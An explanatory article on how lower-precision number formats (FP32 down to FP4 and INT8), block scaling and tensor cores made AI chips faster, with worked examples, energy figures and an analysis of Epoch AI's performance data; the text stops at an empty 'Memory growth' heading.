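# Lower-precision number formats and tensor cores: how AI chips gained speed from FP32 to FP16 and INT8, and why the gain is limited

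## Number formats, matrix multiplication and measures of chip speed

AI chips are processors that do the arithmetic of neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind today's AI. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally designed to draw images. Others, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), were designed for neural networks from the start. Until the mid-2010s, people who trained neural networks mostly used numbers of 32 bits (binary digits) each. Chip makers then added support for 16-bit, 8-bit and most recently 4-bit numbers, along with tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply small matrices in one instruction. Both changes greatly increased speed, partly because a multiplier for shorter numbers takes up less of the chip.

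The gain from shortening numbers is limited. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, and only two more are possible before a number is down to a single bit. How much shorter formats have helped depends on what numbers lose when they are shortened and on how speed is measured.

### Floating-point and integer formats

A number format is a fixed way of writing a number in bits. Most formats in AI are floating-point formats, which work like scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign. A group of exponent bits holds a power of two. The remaining bits, the mantissa, hold the digits after the point of the significand, a number between 1 and 2. The 1 in front of the point is always there, so the chip does not store it. If S, E and M are the contents of the three fields and m is the number of mantissa bits, the value is

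(−1)^S × 2^(E − bias) × (1 + M/2^m)

where the bias is a constant that lets the exponent field, itself never negative, stand for negative powers. Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues (2023), in *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification*, a standard from seven chip and software companies, give this rule for 8-bit, 6-bit and 4-bit numbers. They add one exception: when E is zero, the leading 1 drops out and the power stays at 1 − bias, which fills the gap between zero and the smallest ordinary number. FP32 and FP16 follow the same scheme.

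The number 2.3, for example, is 1.15 × 2^1. FP16 has five exponent bits, ten mantissa bits and a bias of 15, so the exponent field holds 1 + 15 = 16. The exact mantissa value would be 0.15 × 1,024 = 153.6, but the field can only hold a whole number, so the chip rounds it to 154. The stored value is therefore 2 × (1 + 154/1,024) = 2.30078125, about 0.03% too high.

Range and precision are separate properties of a number format. Kharya, in *TensorFloat-32 in the A100 GPU Accelerates AI Training, HPC up to 20x*, compares a format to a ruler, where the exponent bits set the length and the mantissa bits set how fine the marks are. FP16 and BF16 both have 16 bits, but BF16 uses more of them for the exponent and fewer for the mantissa. The number 70,000 is too large for FP16 and overflows to infinity, while BF16 stores it as 70,144. However, BF16 rounds 1.001 to exactly 1, whereas FP16 can distinguish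 the two.

In the table, relative spacing is the gap between a number and the next one the format can represent, as a share of the number, measured just above a power of two. The last three columns show what happens to the number 2.3.

| Format | Sign + exponent + mantissa bits | Largest value | Relative spacing | 2.3 in bits | Value held | Rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 + 8 + 23 | about 3.40 × 10^38 | 2^−23 (0.00001%) | 0 10000000 00100110011001100110011 | 2.29999995 | 0.000002% |
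| TF32 | 1 + 8 + 10 | about 3.40 × 10^38 | 2^−10 (0.1%) | 0 10000000 0010011010 | 2.30078125 | 0.03% |
| FP16 | 1 + 5 + 10 | 65,504 | 2^−10 (0.1%) | 0 10000 0010011010 | 2.30078125 | 0.03% |
| BF16 | 1 + 8 + 7 | about 3.39 × 10^38 | 2^−7 (0.8%) | 0 10000000 0010011 | 2.296875 | 0.14% |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1 + 4 + 3 | 448 | 2^−3 (12.5%) | 0 1000 001 | 2.25 | 2.2% |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1 + 5 + 2 | 57,344 | 2^−2 (25%) | 0 10000 01 | 2.5 | 8.7% |
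| INT8 | 8-bit whole number | 127 | fixed steps of 1 | 00000010 | 2 | 13% |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1 + 2 + 1 | 6 | 2^−1 (50%) | 0 10 0 | 2 | 13% |

Rounding to the nearest representable number produces an error of at most half the gap between neighbouring numbers. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) therefore lists worst-case relative errors of 2^−24 for FP32, 2^−11 for FP16, 2^−8 for BF16 and 2^−2 for E2M1, each half the spacing given above.

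The name TF32 is misleading, because the format's fields add up to only 19 bits. *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (Agullo, Anzt and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 19 bits for arithmetic and 32 for storage. The chip maker NVIDIA calls TF32 a compute mode, meaning that the numbers are stored in memory as FP32 and the tensor core shortens them just before it multiplies. TF32 therefore speeds up the multiplication but does not reduce memory traffic. BF16 is the upper half of an FP32 number, as Vasilev (2026) notes in *Golden Ruler*, so conversion only requires rounding away the lower 16 bits.

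With only eight bits, reserving codes for special values leaves noticeably fewer for ordinary numbers. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) proposed the two FP8 layouts, E4M3 and E5M2, and left infinity out of E4M3. Using the freed codes for ordinary numbers raised E4M3's largest value to 448, from the 240 it would have had under the usual conventions. E5M2 keeps those conventions because it already has enough range, and the same change would have added only three more magnitudes.

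An integer format has no exponent. INT8 holds the whole numbers from −128 to 127, so rounding can cause the same absolute error anywhere in that range, but the relative error is larger for small values. Rounding 2.3 to 2 loses 13%, while rounding 102.3 to 102 loses 0.3%. Software picks a scale factor that spreads a network's values over the available integers.

### Block scaling

FP4 can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The largest is twelve times the smallest nonzero one, which is far too narrow a range for the values in a real network. To cover a wider range, block scaling stores one shared scale factor for each small group of numbers, and each 4-bit code gives a value relative to that scale.

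The scale also takes up space. In the notation of Rouhani and colleagues, a block of k numbers with d bits each and a w-bit scale needs w + kd bits. MXFP4, the 4-bit format in their specification, has an 8-bit scale for each block of 32 numbers, so a block takes 8 + 32 × 4 = 136 bits, or 4.25 bits per value. NVFP4, NVIDIA's version, has an 8-bit scale for each block of 16, so a block takes 8 + 16 × 4 = 72 bits, or 4.5 bits per value (*SharQ*, 2026). It also has a 32-bit scale for each tensor (a whole array of numbers), which is negligible when the array has millions of entries. Moving from a 16-bit format to NVFP4 therefore shrinks storage by a factor of about 3.6 rather than 4.

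The extra quarter of a bit gives NVFP4 a more precise scale. MXFP4 scales can only be powers of two, whereas NVFP4 scales are E4M3 numbers with three mantissa bits. Suppose the largest value in a block is 0.9 and another is 0.23. The basic MX rule takes the largest power of two that does not exceed 0.9, which is 0.5, and divides it by 4, the largest power of two that FP4 can express, giving a scale of 0.125. Dividing 0.9 by this scale gives 7.2, which exceeds FP4's maximum of 6, so the value is stored as 6 and decoded as 0.75, an error of 17%. Rounding the scale up to 0.25 avoids the clipping, but 0.9 is then decoded as 1.0 and the code for 6 is unused. In NVFP4 the scale can be close to 0.9/6 = 0.15. The nearest E4M3 number is 0.15625, with which 0.9 is decoded as 0.9375 and 0.23 as 0.234, errors of 4% and 2%. (This leaves out the tensor-wide scale, which would shift the numbers slightly.)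 NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) notes that the largest value in every block of 16, and so at least 6.25% of all values, keeps nearly FP8 precision.

Smaller blocks help as well, since one unusually large number spoils the scale for 15 neighbours instead of 31.

### A layer as a matrix multiplication

A neural network layer takes a list of input numbers and produces a list of outputs. In the common fully connected layer, each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, and training adjusts the weights. If the weights for one output are 0.5, −1, 2 and 1.5 and the inputs are 2, 3, 1 and 4, the chip starts from zero and adds 0.5 × 2 to get 1, then −1 × 3 to get −2, then 2 × 1 to get 0, and then 1.5 × 4 to get 6. Each of these four steps is a multiply-add, and multiply-adds make up nearly all the work of a large network.

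NVIDIA illustrates the idea with a layer of four inputs and eight outputs. Each output takes four multiply-adds, so the layer takes 32. Chips usually process several examples together as a batch, which makes the inputs a matrix too. For a batch of three, the layer multiplies an 8 × 4 matrix of weights by a 4 × 3 matrix of inputs, which produces 24 results and takes 96 multiply-adds. In general, multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes M × N × K multiply-adds, according to NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User Guide*. A multiply-add conventionally counts as two operations, so this batch takes 192 operations. Training roughly triples the count, to about 576, because working out how to change the weights requires two more matrix multiplications of the same size.

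A layer of realistic size, with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, needs about 34 million operations for one input list and 34 billion for a batch of 1,024. IBM Research's *How low-precision computing boosts efficiency* estimates that an 8-billion-parameter language model performs over 20 trillion operations to process 1,000 tokens (word fragments) and generate 1,000 more.

Low precision affects the multiplication and the addition in a multiply-add very differently. If a chip kept its running sum in BF16 and repeatedly added 1, the sum would stop growing at 256. Above 256, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 2 apart, so 257 falls exactly between two of them, and the standard rule for ties rounds it back to 256. An FP32 sum would stop growing at 16,777,216. The worst-case error of a sum grows in proportion to the number of terms, n. Shi notes that the error grows only with the square root of n if the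 individual rounding errors average out to zero, and that this matches observed errors far better. Even then, a BF16 running sum of 4,096 terms could be off by around 64 × 2^−8, or a quarter, of the combined size of its terms. For FP32, the figure is about four millionths.

Chips therefore commonly multiply in a short format and add in a longer one. IBM Research puts low-precision multiplication at over 90% of the operations in training or running a model, a figure that presumably includes the accompanying additions. Block scaling works well with this arrangement because all the products within a block share two scale factors, one from each matrix. The tensor core can therefore add the raw 4-bit products first and apply the scales once per block.

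### Measures of speed

FLOP/s stands for floating-point operations per second. Chipmakers use OP/s for integer formats, which have no floating point. A teraFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second, and a petaFLOP/s is a thousand trillion.

Peak throughput is the most operations per second that a chip can do in a given format, according to its specification sheet. It assumes that every arithmetic unit is busy on every clock cycle. For the A100, a GPU that NVIDIA introduced in 2020, *Mixed-Precision Communication-Avoiding SGD for Generalized Linear Models on GPUs* (2026) gives a tensor-core peak of 312 teraFLOP/s for both FP16 and BF16. NVIDIA puts that at 16 times the chip's FP32 rate and twice its TF32 rate, which implies 19.5 and 156 teraFLOP/s. The FP32 figure is for the chip's ordinary arithmetic units, so the sixteenfold gap reflects both shorter numbers and the use of tensor cores.

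Chipmakers also quote a sparse peak, which applies when half the entries of a matrix are zero in a set pattern and the chip can skip them. NVIDIA says this doubles the A100's throughput to 624 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit formats. The dense peak is the figure for ordinary matrices. Comparisons between chips should use the same kind of peak and the same number format. NVIDIA gives its Blackwell Ultra GPU a dense NVFP4 peak of up to 15 petaFLOP/s, three times the chip's FP8 rate. That is 48 times the A100's dense 16-bit peak, but it compares 4-bit operations with 16-bit ones. For this reason, Agullo and colleagues hope the field will stop quoting bare FLOP/s, and would rather measure how much information a chip processes in a given time and with a given amount of energy.

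Utilisation is the speed a chip reaches on a real task divided by its peak throughput. An A100 running at its 16-bit peak would finish the 34 billion operations of the larger layer above in 0.11 milliseconds. If it took 0.2 milliseconds, utilisation would be 55%. Chips often fall short of their peak because they have to wait for data, and also because some steps in a network are not matrix multiplications. In NVIDIA's comparison of the A100 with its predecessor, the V100, TF32 made peak throughput for training with 32-bit variables ten times higher, but actual training runs were only two to six times faster.

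Long-run comparisons of chips mostly use peak performance figures. The research organisation Epoch AI, whose database covers more than 180 AI chips, takes its computing performance figures from the makers' datasheets, so they describe the most the hardware could do.

The usual yardstick for progress in chips is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip's circuits, doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, first proposed in 1965 that the number doubled every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Moore's law is an empirical trend, not a physical law. NVIDIA says its A100 chip has 54.2 billion transistors. Speed can grow faster or slower than the transistor count, depending on how designers use the transistors.

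Trends in computing are given as either doubling times or yearly growth rates. A quantity that doubles every T years grows by a factor of 2^(1/T) each year. Moore's law, with its doubling time of two years, therefore implies a yearly factor of 2^(1/2) = 1.41, or 41% growth a year. A doubling time of 2.3 years gives 2^(1/2.3) = 1.35, or 35% a year. A yearly growth rate g corresponds to a doubling time of ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. Small differences in doubling time compound, so over ten years a quantity grows by a factor of 32 if it doubles every two years, but only about 20 if it doubles every 2.3 years.

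## Why narrow formats and tensor cores are faster

The A100 is sixteen times faster at 16-bit tensor-core arithmetic than at FP32 arithmetic for two reasons. Shorter numbers need smaller multipliers that use less energy, so a chip can fit and power more multipliers. Tensor cores also use less energy per multiplication to read instructions and move data. Each change increases the benefit of the other, so the gain is hard to divide between them.

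### Smaller multipliers

A chip multiplies binary numbers much as people do long multiplication on paper. It multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, shifts the results into the right columns and adds them up. Each pair of digits needs its own logic gate, so multiplying two p-bit numbers takes p² gates, plus a similar number of small adders to combine the results.

For example, 1.5 has the significand 1.1 in binary. To multiply 1.5 by 1.5 in FP4, the chip forms four one-bit products, which add up to 10.01 in binary, or 2.25. The exponents need less circuitry, because the chip only has to add them.

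A floating-point multiplier has to include the leading 1 that the format doesn't store. FP32 stores 23 mantissa bits, so its multiplier needs a 24 × 24 array with 576 gates. Counting the same way, the online chip encyclopedia WikiChip gives 121 gates for FP16 and 64 for BF16. By these counts, a BF16 multiplier should be 53% of the size of an FP16 one and 11% of the size of an FP32 one. *BFloat16* (Wang and Kanwar, 2019) reports similar ratios for silicon area, about half and an eighth.

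| Format | Significand bits | Gates in the array | Gates relative to FP32 | Storage relative to FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 24 | 576 | 100% | 100% |
| TF32 | 11 | 121 | 21% | 100% |
| FP16 | 11 | 121 | 21% | 50% |
| BF16 | 8 | 64 | 11% | 50% |
| INT8 | 8 | 64 | 11% | 25% |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 16 | 2.8% | 25% |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 3 | 9 | 1.6% | 25% |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 4 | 0.7% | 12.5% |

Going from FP32 to FP4 shrinks the multiplier array by a factor of 144, but storage and memory traffic only by a factor of 8, or slightly less with block scaling. An adder's size, like storage, grows roughly in proportion to the number of bits, because it adds each column of bits only once.

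The square rule applies only to the gate array that multiplies the significands, not to the surrounding circuits, such as those that handle exponents. *Jack Unit* (2025) reports that this array makes up 73% of the area of a BF16 multiplier but only 54% of an FP8 one. If the array shrank exactly fourfold, as the gate counts predict, these shares imply that the complete FP8 multiplier would be about a third the size of the BF16 one.

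When significands are this short, a single bit makes a large difference to the size of the multiplier. *The AetherFloat Family* (2026) proposes an 8-bit format with no hidden leading 1, which needs a 3 × 3 multiplier array where E4M3 needs 4 × 4. The complete multiply-add unit is 33% smaller, but the format has one less bit of precision.

FP8's large efficiency advantage over INT8 in the table doesn't account for addition. Unlike an integer adder, a floating-point adder has to shift one of the numbers so that their exponents match before adding them, then shift and round the result. *INT v.s. FP* (Chen, Wu et al., 2025) compared block-scaled formats at equal throughput and found that the integer versions needed less area and energy than the floating-point ones.

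### Energy and data movement

The most widely used figures for the energy of chip arithmetic come from a 2014 talk by the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz. They are for a long-outdated 45-nanometre manufacturing process, but the ratios between them are still useful. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), by NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, lists them alongside circuit areas for the same process. The energies are in picojoules, or trillionths of a joule.

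| Operation | Energy (picojoules) | Area (square micrometres) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer addition | 0.03 | 36 |
| 32-bit integer addition | 0.1 | 137 |
| 8-bit integer multiplication | 0.2 | 282 |
| 32-bit integer multiplication | 3.1 | 3,495 |
| FP16 addition | 0.4 | 1,360 |
| FP32 addition | 0.9 | 4,184 |
| FP16 multiplication | 1.1 | 1,640 |
| FP32 multiplication | 3.7 | 7,700 |
| Reading 32 bits from a small on-chip memory | 5 | – |
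| Reading 32 bits from main memory (DRAM) | 640 | – |

The FP32 multiplier is 4.7 times as large as the FP16 one, close to the 4.8 that the square rule predicts. For integers, going from 8 to 32 bits makes a multiplier 12 times as large but an adder only 3.8 times as large.

Adding up the entries shows roughly how much energy and area a complete multiply-add needs. In FP32 it takes 4.6 picojoules and about 11,900 square micrometres. Doing everything in FP16 would cut the area to a quarter. If only the multiplication is in FP16, the area falls by half, to about 5,800 square micrometres, because the FP32 adder is as large as before. INT8 multiplication with a 32-bit integer sum takes 0.3 picojoules and about 420 square micrometres.

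Moving data can take far more energy than arithmetic. If a chip fetched both inputs of every FP32 multiply-add from main memory, the fetching would use 1,280 picojoules and the arithmetic 4.6. With 16-bit numbers, one 32-bit read delivers two values, which halves the energy per value. A chip saves much more energy by fetching a number once and using it many times.

Storing numbers in a shorter format can speed up training even when the multiplication format stays the same. Google's TPUs multiply in BF16 even if the software stores its numbers in FP32. Wang and Kanwar report that when Google's engineers also stored numbers in BF16, training sped up by 4% to 47% depending on the model, averaging 13.9%.

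Newer manufacturing processes have lowered these energies. Dally puts a 16-bit integer addition at 0.032 picojoules in a 28-nanometre process, down from 0.05 in the 45-nanometre process. An experimental NVIDIA chip in a 5-nanometre process reached 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, or about 0.01 picojoules per operation, including data movement within the chip. That test used 4-bit numbers, a very low voltage and inputs in which half the values were zero, so only part of the improvement comes from the newer process. Block scaling added 0.8% to the chip's energy use in one test.

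Energy limits speed because a chip can only get rid of so much heat. Until about 2004, transistors ran at lower voltages as they shrank, and power per unit of chip area stayed constant. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, notes that this trend, called Dennard scaling, has since ended, so packing in more transistors now increases power density. A trillion operations per second at 1 picojoule each use 1 watt. At a fixed power limit, reducing the energy per operation therefore allows more operations per second.

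### From single multiply-adds to whole matrices

Before a processor can calculate, it has to fetch an instruction from memory, decode it to work out which circuits to use, and read the input numbers. On a general-purpose processor, these steps use nearly all the energy. Dally gives the example of an ARM processor core that uses 250 picojoules per instruction, almost 8,000 times the energy of a 16-bit addition in the same manufacturing process.

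GPUs waste less energy because one instruction controls many arithmetic units at once. Even so, Dally estimates the overhead at 30 picojoules per operation on a 45-nanometre process. An FP16 multiply-add takes 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead uses 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic.

The solution is to do more arithmetic with each instruction. In 2016, NVIDIA's Pascal GPUs introduced an instruction that multiplies four pairs of numbers and adds up the products (a four-term dot product). The following year, Volta introduced one that multiplies whole matrices.

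| Instruction | Energy for arithmetic | Overhead | Overhead relative to arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One FP16 multiply-add | 1.5 pJ | 30 pJ | 2,000% |
| Four-term dot product | 6 pJ | 30 pJ | 500% |
| FP16 matrix multiplication | 110 pJ | 30 pJ | 27% |
| INT8 matrix multiplication | 160 pJ | 30 pJ | 19% |

The last two percentages follow from the energies in the table. Dally's *Scaling of Machine Learning* (2018) also gives 27% for the FP16 matrix instruction, but his 2023 slides list 22% and 16% beside the same energies.

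Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 multiply-adds. If the FP16 matrix instruction does one such multiplication, the total energy per multiply-add falls from 31.5 picojoules to 9 with the dot product and 2.2 with the matrix instruction. That is a fourteenfold saving with no change of format. At these energies, the V100's 300-watt power budget would support about 19 teraFLOP/s with single multiply-adds and about 270 with matrix instructions. (The real chip uses a newer process and also needs power for its memory.)

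Narrow formats save a larger share of the energy when they are used with matrix instructions. By these figures, halving the energy of the arithmetic would save 39% on a matrix instruction but only 2% on a single multiply-add, where overhead uses most of the energy.

Matrix instructions also reduce data movement. The 64 multiply-adds in a 4 × 4 matrix product would read 128 input numbers if done separately, but the two matrices contain only 32 numbers. A unit that computes the whole product can read each number once and use it four times. With n × n matrices, it can use each number n times.

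### Google's first TPU

Google took the same idea much further in its first TPU, which it has used in its data centres since 2015 to run trained networks. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes a grid of 256 × 256 cells, each of which multiplies two 8-bit integers and adds the product to a sum. The 65,536 cells run at 700 million cycles per second, and each multiply-add counts as two operations, so the peak is 92 trillion operations per second.

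The grid is a systolic array, in which data move from cell to cell in step with the clock. Each cell holds one weight. Inputs enter from the left and travel right, while partial sums travel down. To compute the earlier output, a column of four cells would hold the weights 0.5, −1, 2 and 1.5 and receive the inputs 2, 3, 1 and 4.

1. In the first cycle, the top cell computes 0.5 × 2 = 1 and passes the 1 down.
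2. In the second cycle, the next cell adds −1 × 3 and passes on −2. The input 2 has meanwhile moved right to the next column, which holds the weights for another output, and the top cell has started on the next example in the batch.
3. In the third cycle, the third cell adds 2 × 1 and passes on 0.
4. In the fourth cycle, the bottom cell adds 1.5 × 4, and the finished output, 6, leaves the column.

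The cells don't need to access memory to get their weights or store partial sums. In the full grid, the chip reads each input once and uses it in 256 columns. Jouppi estimates that this arrangement cuts the energy overhead per calculation more than tenfold.

The array needs very few instructions. A single 12-byte instruction can send a whole batch through the array, which for a batch of 200 means 13 million multiply-adds. The control circuits take up 2% of the chip's area, compared with about a quarter for the matrix unit. On Google's workloads, the TPU was on average 15 to 30 times faster than GPUs and general-purpose processors of the time, although it often ran well below its peak speed.

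The TPU multiplies 8-bit numbers but adds the products in 32 bits. The largest possible product, −128 × −128, is 16,384. Two such products can overflow a 16-bit sum, while a 32-bit sum has room for about 131,000 of them.

### Volta's tensor core and wide sums

NVIDIA added much smaller matrix units to a general-purpose GPU. Volta's tensor core computes D = AB + C, where all four are 4 × 4 matrices. It multiplies the FP16 inputs A and B, keeps every bit of each product, and produces the sum in FP32 (Larkin, 2018, *Using Volta Tensor Cores*). Programs usually have a group of threads multiply 16 × 16 matrices, which the hardware splits into 4 × 4 pieces.

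The V100, the main Volta chip, has 5,120 ordinary arithmetic units and 640 tensor cores, according to training slides from OLCF (2019), a US supercomputing centre. An ordinary unit does one FP32 multiply-add per cycle and a tensor core does 64, so each cycle the tensor cores can do 40,960 multiply-adds in total and the ordinary units 5,120. This eightfold ratio matches NVIDIA's peak figures of 125 teraFLOP/s for the tensor cores and 15.7 teraFLOP/s for the ordinary units.

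Measured speeds showed a similar advantage. Researchers at SeRC, a Swedish centre for scientific computing, got up to 83 teraFLOP/s out of the tensor cores, or 66% of the peak. This was seven times the speed they measured in ordinary FP32 and three times that in ordinary FP16.

An FP16 significand has 11 bits, so the product of two significands has at most 22 bits and fits within FP32's 24. Multiplication in the tensor core therefore adds no rounding error. Google made a similar choice for its second TPU. Jouppi says Google's software already stored FP32 numbers as BF16 to save space. The chip multiplied in BF16, kept every bit of the product and added in FP32, so it could match the software's results with much smaller multipliers.

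Wide sums avoid the rounding errors that build up in short ones, but they need larger circuits, which take up a lot of space relative to very small multipliers. *MX-like Tensor Core for LLM Inference* (Zhao, Ao and colleagues, 2026) works through a case that multiplies E4M3 numbers by FP4 ones. Each product of two significands has only 6 bits, but the full products can be as small as 2^−10 or larger than 2,000, so the circuit needs 25 bits to add four of them without losing any digits. Applying the block scales widens the result to 32 bits, and adding it to the running sum takes 41.

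Designers can save space by storing the running sum in fewer bits, at some risk to accuracy. In a design for MXFP8, the block-scaled version of FP8, *MIAO* (2026) cut the sum's mantissa from 7 bits to 5, which reduced the array's area by 12.7% and its energy use by 13.9%. Narrowing the exponent from 8 bits to 5 saved only 2.6% of the area and 0.9% of the energy.

### Why speed usually doubles when the bits halve

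The A100's peak speed doubles at each step from TF32 to FP16, INT8 and 4-bit integers. *Deep Learning Hardware* (Dally, 2022) gives dense peaks of 156 trillion operations per second for TF32, 312 for FP16, 624 for INT8 and 1,248 for 4-bit integers. These gains don't follow the square rule, which suggests that halving the length of a number should allow four times as many multipliers. FP16 is twice as fast as TF32 even though both need the same multiplier, and 4-bit integers are only twice as fast as INT8 even though a 4-bit multiplier needs only a quarter of the gates of an 8-bit one.

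The peaks instead depend on the number of bits each value occupies in storage. This is probably because the wires and on-chip memories that feed a tensor core deliver a fixed number of bits per cycle, so twice as many values arrive when each is half as long. *MFSA* (2026) describes a design based on the same principle, with a 24 × 24 multiplier that can split into two, four or eight narrower ones, all feeding FP32 sums. By gate count, four FP16 multipliers would fit in the space of one FP32 multiplier, but the design uses only two, matching the halved length of the numbers.

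Google's first TPU comes closer to the square rule. It runs at half speed if either the weights or the inputs have 16 bits, and at quarter speed if both do. This is because its cells can multiply only 8-bit numbers, and a 16-bit multiplication takes four 8-bit ones.

Doubling is a design choice, and chipmakers can depart from it, as NVIDIA did with Blackwell Ultra's threefold step from FP8 to NVFP4.

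### Structured sparsity

A chip can save time by skipping multiplications by zero, because they add nothing to a sum. Many weights in a trained network are close to zero, and software can set them to exactly zero and then retrain the network to recover the lost accuracy. Dally said in 2018 that this can remove about 70% of the weights.

The zeros are scattered irregularly, so a chip has to keep track of where they are, and some of its units sit idle while others are still busy. Dally wrote in 2022 that this extra work easily cancels out the savings. Two experimental chips designed for irregular zeros, EIE and SCNN, brought only marginal gains once he counted the whole system.

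Starting with the A100, NVIDIA addressed this by requiring a fixed pattern called 2:4, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The chip stores the other two weights along with their positions. For each group of four, it picks out the two matching inputs and does two multiplications instead of four. Every group takes the same amount of work, so no unit has to wait for another. Each position needs only two bits to identify one place out of four, so a group of four FP16 weights takes up 36 bits instead of 64.

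The chip therefore finishes in half the time. Makers calculate the sparse peak by dividing the number of operations in the original, dense multiplication by this shorter time. An A100 with a sparse peak of 624 teraFLOP/s still performs only 312 trillion operations per second, and the rest are multiplications by zero that it skips. The doubled figure fairly describes the chip's speed only for networks that fit the pattern.

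The GPU rental company Spheron notes that NVIDIA's marketing leads with sparse figures, and the labels are easily left off. Dally's 2023 slide on the H100, the A100's successor, lists 1 petaFLOP/s for TF32 without marking it as a dense or sparse peak, although it clearly labels both kinds for other formats. The TF32 figure must be the sparse peak, because Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) gives a dense figure of 495 teraFLOP/s, about half that.

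### Separating the two causes

Some chips can do FP16 arithmetic in both their ordinary units and their tensor cores, so the two can be compared. The table shows dense peaks in teraFLOP/s, mostly from Epoch AI's hardware data.

| Chip | FP32 | Ordinary FP16 | TF32 | Tensor-FP16 | Total gain over FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 16 | 31 | – | 125 | 8 times |
| A100 (2020) | 19.5 | 78 | 156 | 312 | 16 times |
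| H100 (2022) | 67 | 134 | 495 | 990 | 15 times |

One way to divide the gain is to measure the change of format first and then the move to tensor cores. On the V100, going from FP32 to ordinary FP16 doubles the speed, and the tensor cores multiply it by another four. On the A100, each step multiplies the speed by four. On the H100, the format change doubles the speed, and the tensor cores multiply it by another 7.4.

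TF32 allows the opposite order, in which software first moves its FP32 numbers to the tensor cores and later shortens them to 16 bits. On the A100, the first step increases peak speed eightfold and the second doubles it again.

| Chip | Format first | Tensor cores first |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | format 2 × tensor cores 4 | – |
| A100 | format 4 × tensor cores 4 | tensor cores 8 × format 2 |
| H100 | format 2 × tensor cores 7.4 | tensor cores 7.4 × format 2 |

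The A100's sixteenfold gain is four doublings. The narrower format accounts for two of them if it is counted before the tensor cores, but only one if it is counted after, and both counts are equally valid. On the H100, the format accounts for about one doubling out of four in either order. The chips differ because NVIDIA gave the A100's ordinary units an FP16 rate four times their FP32 rate, then returned to a factor of two in the H100.

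The calculation that starts with the tensor cores also attributes to them some of the gain that comes from using fewer bits. TF32 drops 13 of FP32's 23 mantissa bits, which already shrinks the multiplier array from 576 gates to 121. Going from TF32 to FP16 then halves storage but saves no gates.

A clean test would need a tensor core that multiplies full FP32 numbers, which none of these three chips has. Google's later TPUs offer a rough substitute. Wang and Kanwar say that these chips can multiply FP32 numbers by running them through the BF16 matrix unit several times. A 24-bit significand splits into three 8-bit pieces, so an exact product takes nine passes, though skipping the least significant pieces would reduce that number. On the same matrix unit, BF16 could therefore be up to nine times as fast as FP32, far more than the factor of two that the TF32 comparison suggests.

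Other design changes also add speed. According to Epoch AI's 2023 report, these include data compression in hardware and the removal of unnecessary buffers, and NVIDIA probably also optimised the H100 for the shorter formats. For some newer chips, the gain from the shorter format can't be separated from the gain from tensor cores. For example, Epoch AI's data list the same speed for ordinary FP16 and tensor-FP16 on NVIDIA's B200.

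The V100's gate counts show how closely the two causes are linked. The arrays of its 5,120 FP32 multipliers need about 2.9 million gates. The tensor cores have eight times as many multipliers, but their arrays need only about 5 million gates because the multipliers are FP16. The same number of FP32 multipliers would have needed nearly 24 million gates and twice as many bits of input per cycle.

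## What Epoch AI's performance data show

The V100, A100 and H100, which gained 8, 16 and 15 times over FP32, are all flagship data-centre chips from one company. Epoch AI compared number formats across a much wider range of hardware in its November 2023 study and later updates. On average, it found that tensor-FP16 was between 8 and 11 times as fast as FP32. These averages are reasonable as rough figures, but individual chips vary very widely. Epoch also published two misleading figures from the same data, a 59-fold gain for the H100 and a growth rate of 36% a year for FP16.

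### The 2023 study

Epoch AI collected specifications for 47 AI chips from 2010 to 2023 that researchers commonly used in machine-learning experiments. It compared them with 1,948 other GPUs from 2006 to 2021, most of which had little to do with AI. The AI chips had a higher median speed in FP32 (ordinary 32-bit arithmetic), but both groups improved at nearly the same rate, doubling in speed about every 2.3 years, with an uncertainty range of 2.1 to 2.6 years for the AI chips.

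The extra speed came from the newer formats. The study divided each AI chip's dense peak performance in a shorter format by its FP32 peak, then averaged these ratios. The table also shows how long FP32 speed would take to grow by the same factor, at one doubling every 2.3 years. An eightfold gain is three doublings, or 6.9 years.

| Format | Average gain over FP32 | Equivalent years of FP32 progress | H100's gain over FP32 | Equivalent years of FP32 progress |
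|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF32 | 5 times | 5.3 | 7 times | 6.5 |
| Tensor-FP16 | 8 times | 6.9 | 15 times | 9.0 |
| INT8 | 13 times | 8.5 | 30 times | 11.3 |
| INT4 | 18 times | 9.6 | – | – |

Epoch AI equates the gains from lower-precision formats to "3-9 years" of FP32 progress. The upper end is about right for INT8, but three years of FP32 progress give only a 2.5-fold gain, half the smallest average in the table. With the study's own doubling time, the range should be about 5 to 10 years. The uncertainty in the doubling time matters less, since an eightfold gain is still equivalent to between 6.3 and 7.8 years. Users get these gains gradually because software has to change too. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) covers that delay.

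The 2023 averages come from only 7 chips for TF32, 8 for tensor-FP16 and 10 for INT8, and the study gives no growth rate for any of these formats. It also left out chips that were no faster in a shorter format than in a longer one, to exclude hardware without dedicated circuits. The averages therefore describe the gain for chips designed for the format, which is larger than the typical chip of the period gained. Epoch AI calls the eightfold figure "very speculative".

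### Memory growth

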